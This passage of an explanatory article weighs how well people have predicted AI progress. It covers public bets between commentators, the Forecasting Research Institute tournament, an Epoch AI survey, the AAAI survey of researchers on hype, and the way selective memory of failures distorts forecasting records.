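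The mathematical task could also be hard to judge. Marcus and Brundage later specified that the system must correctly convert all 20 papers in a test drawn from different fields. AI has already written Lean versions of much longer proofs, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that a valid Lean proof can differ from the argument in the paper. The judges may have to decide whether such a proof counts.

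Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, while Marcus will donate $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if he does. If p is Brundage's chance of winning, the bet is even for him when

2,000p = 20,000(1 − p)

This gives p = 10/11, or about 91%. Marcus needed only a 9% chance of winning to make the bet worthwhile, so the odds show that Brundage was confident but are weak evidence of what Marcus believed. Early in 2025, the 54 participants in Metaculus' forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83% chance.

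Another sceptic, Remmelt, bet Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025) defines a crash as at least two of three conditions: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion. Because OpenAI and Anthropic earn many times those amounts, Remmelt will almost certainly have to pay $5,000. He stood to win $25,000, so the bet made sense for him if he thought the chance of a crash was above one in six.

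### What groups of forecasters got wrong

Participants in a forecasting tournament all answer the same questions, whereas famous people choose what to predict. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions, and experts in subjects such as AI and biology.

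When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the results AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
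| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely event does not prove a forecaster wrong. If a forecaster gives many different events a 2.3% chance, about one in 43 should happen. Here four results were all better than expected, which suggests that the forecasts shared an error. But these aren't four independent mistakes, because the same improvement in language models led to all four results.

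The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general, either. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than a simple program that extended existing trends, which supports Todd's advice to take trends seriously. The program did well partly because some questions were about slow changes, and it would fail to predict a sudden breakthrough or crash.

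AI researchers were even further off about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem around 2054. OpenAI's model did so in September 2026.

But his claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

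| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

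These enthusiasts did well on mathematics, expected too much progress in programming and too little in hacking, and greatly underestimated revenue. They already followed AI closely, so their success is weak evidence of what other people expected. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of unusually rapid progress, also underestimated revenue. According to Todd, events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but in September 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion the scenario projected for the largest AI company.

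A booster or critic who correctly predicted this year's benchmark scores has not earned much trust about the distant future, including AGI. In the Epoch AI survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made short-term forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected them later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction.

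### What AI researchers think of the hype

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked researchers about public perceptions of AI for a report it published in March 2025. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed that perceptions of AI's abilities match reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, chaired the group behind the chapter that gives these results, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and concludes there that respondents thought AI was overhyped.

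Most of them probably meant that, but the question wasn't that specific, and someone who thought the public underestimated AI would also have disagreed that perceptions match reality. Respondents also chose whether to answer this part of the survey, and only 36% did. The full report, by AAAI (2025), gives a total of 475 respondents, so about 171 people answered these questions and about 135 of them saw a mismatch, which is fewer than three in ten of everyone surveyed.

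The survey is better evidence that researchers want more checking. Of those who answered, 78% supported a community effort to check claims about AI. A majority also wanted a public collection of predictions that someone would regularly compare with what happened. The chapter puts support at 59%, but its figures for "agree" and "strongly agree" add up to 69%.

### How memorable failures distort the record

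A collection of predictions can mislead if its compilers pick the most memorable ones. Suppose boosters make 100 predictions and 60 come true. If commentators repeat half of the 40 failures but only one in 20 of the successes, readers will see 20 failures and three successes and conclude that boosters are right 13% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. A booster who collects critics' worst mistakes can create the same false impression of critics.

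AI Forecast Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions". By September 2026 it had marked one of five settled forecasts as correct. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, and extreme predictions usually fail, so this result is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. Critics' correct predictions are also easy to forget, because when someone correctly predicts that an invention won't arrive in a given year, journalists have no event to report.

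Counting successes also ignores how confident people were. The ledger's one success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky, a writer who warns of extinction from AI, put the chance at a little over 16%, while Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who took the other side, put it below 8%. Yudkowsky deserves more credit than Christiano, but he too thought an AI would probably not win gold by then.

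Citing only a forecaster's successes can be as misleading as citing only the failures. Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. In April 2025 Schmidt had also predicted that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, and it did not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament avoids much of this problem because its organisers chose the questions in advance and score everyone's forecasts. More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts put it at 9%.
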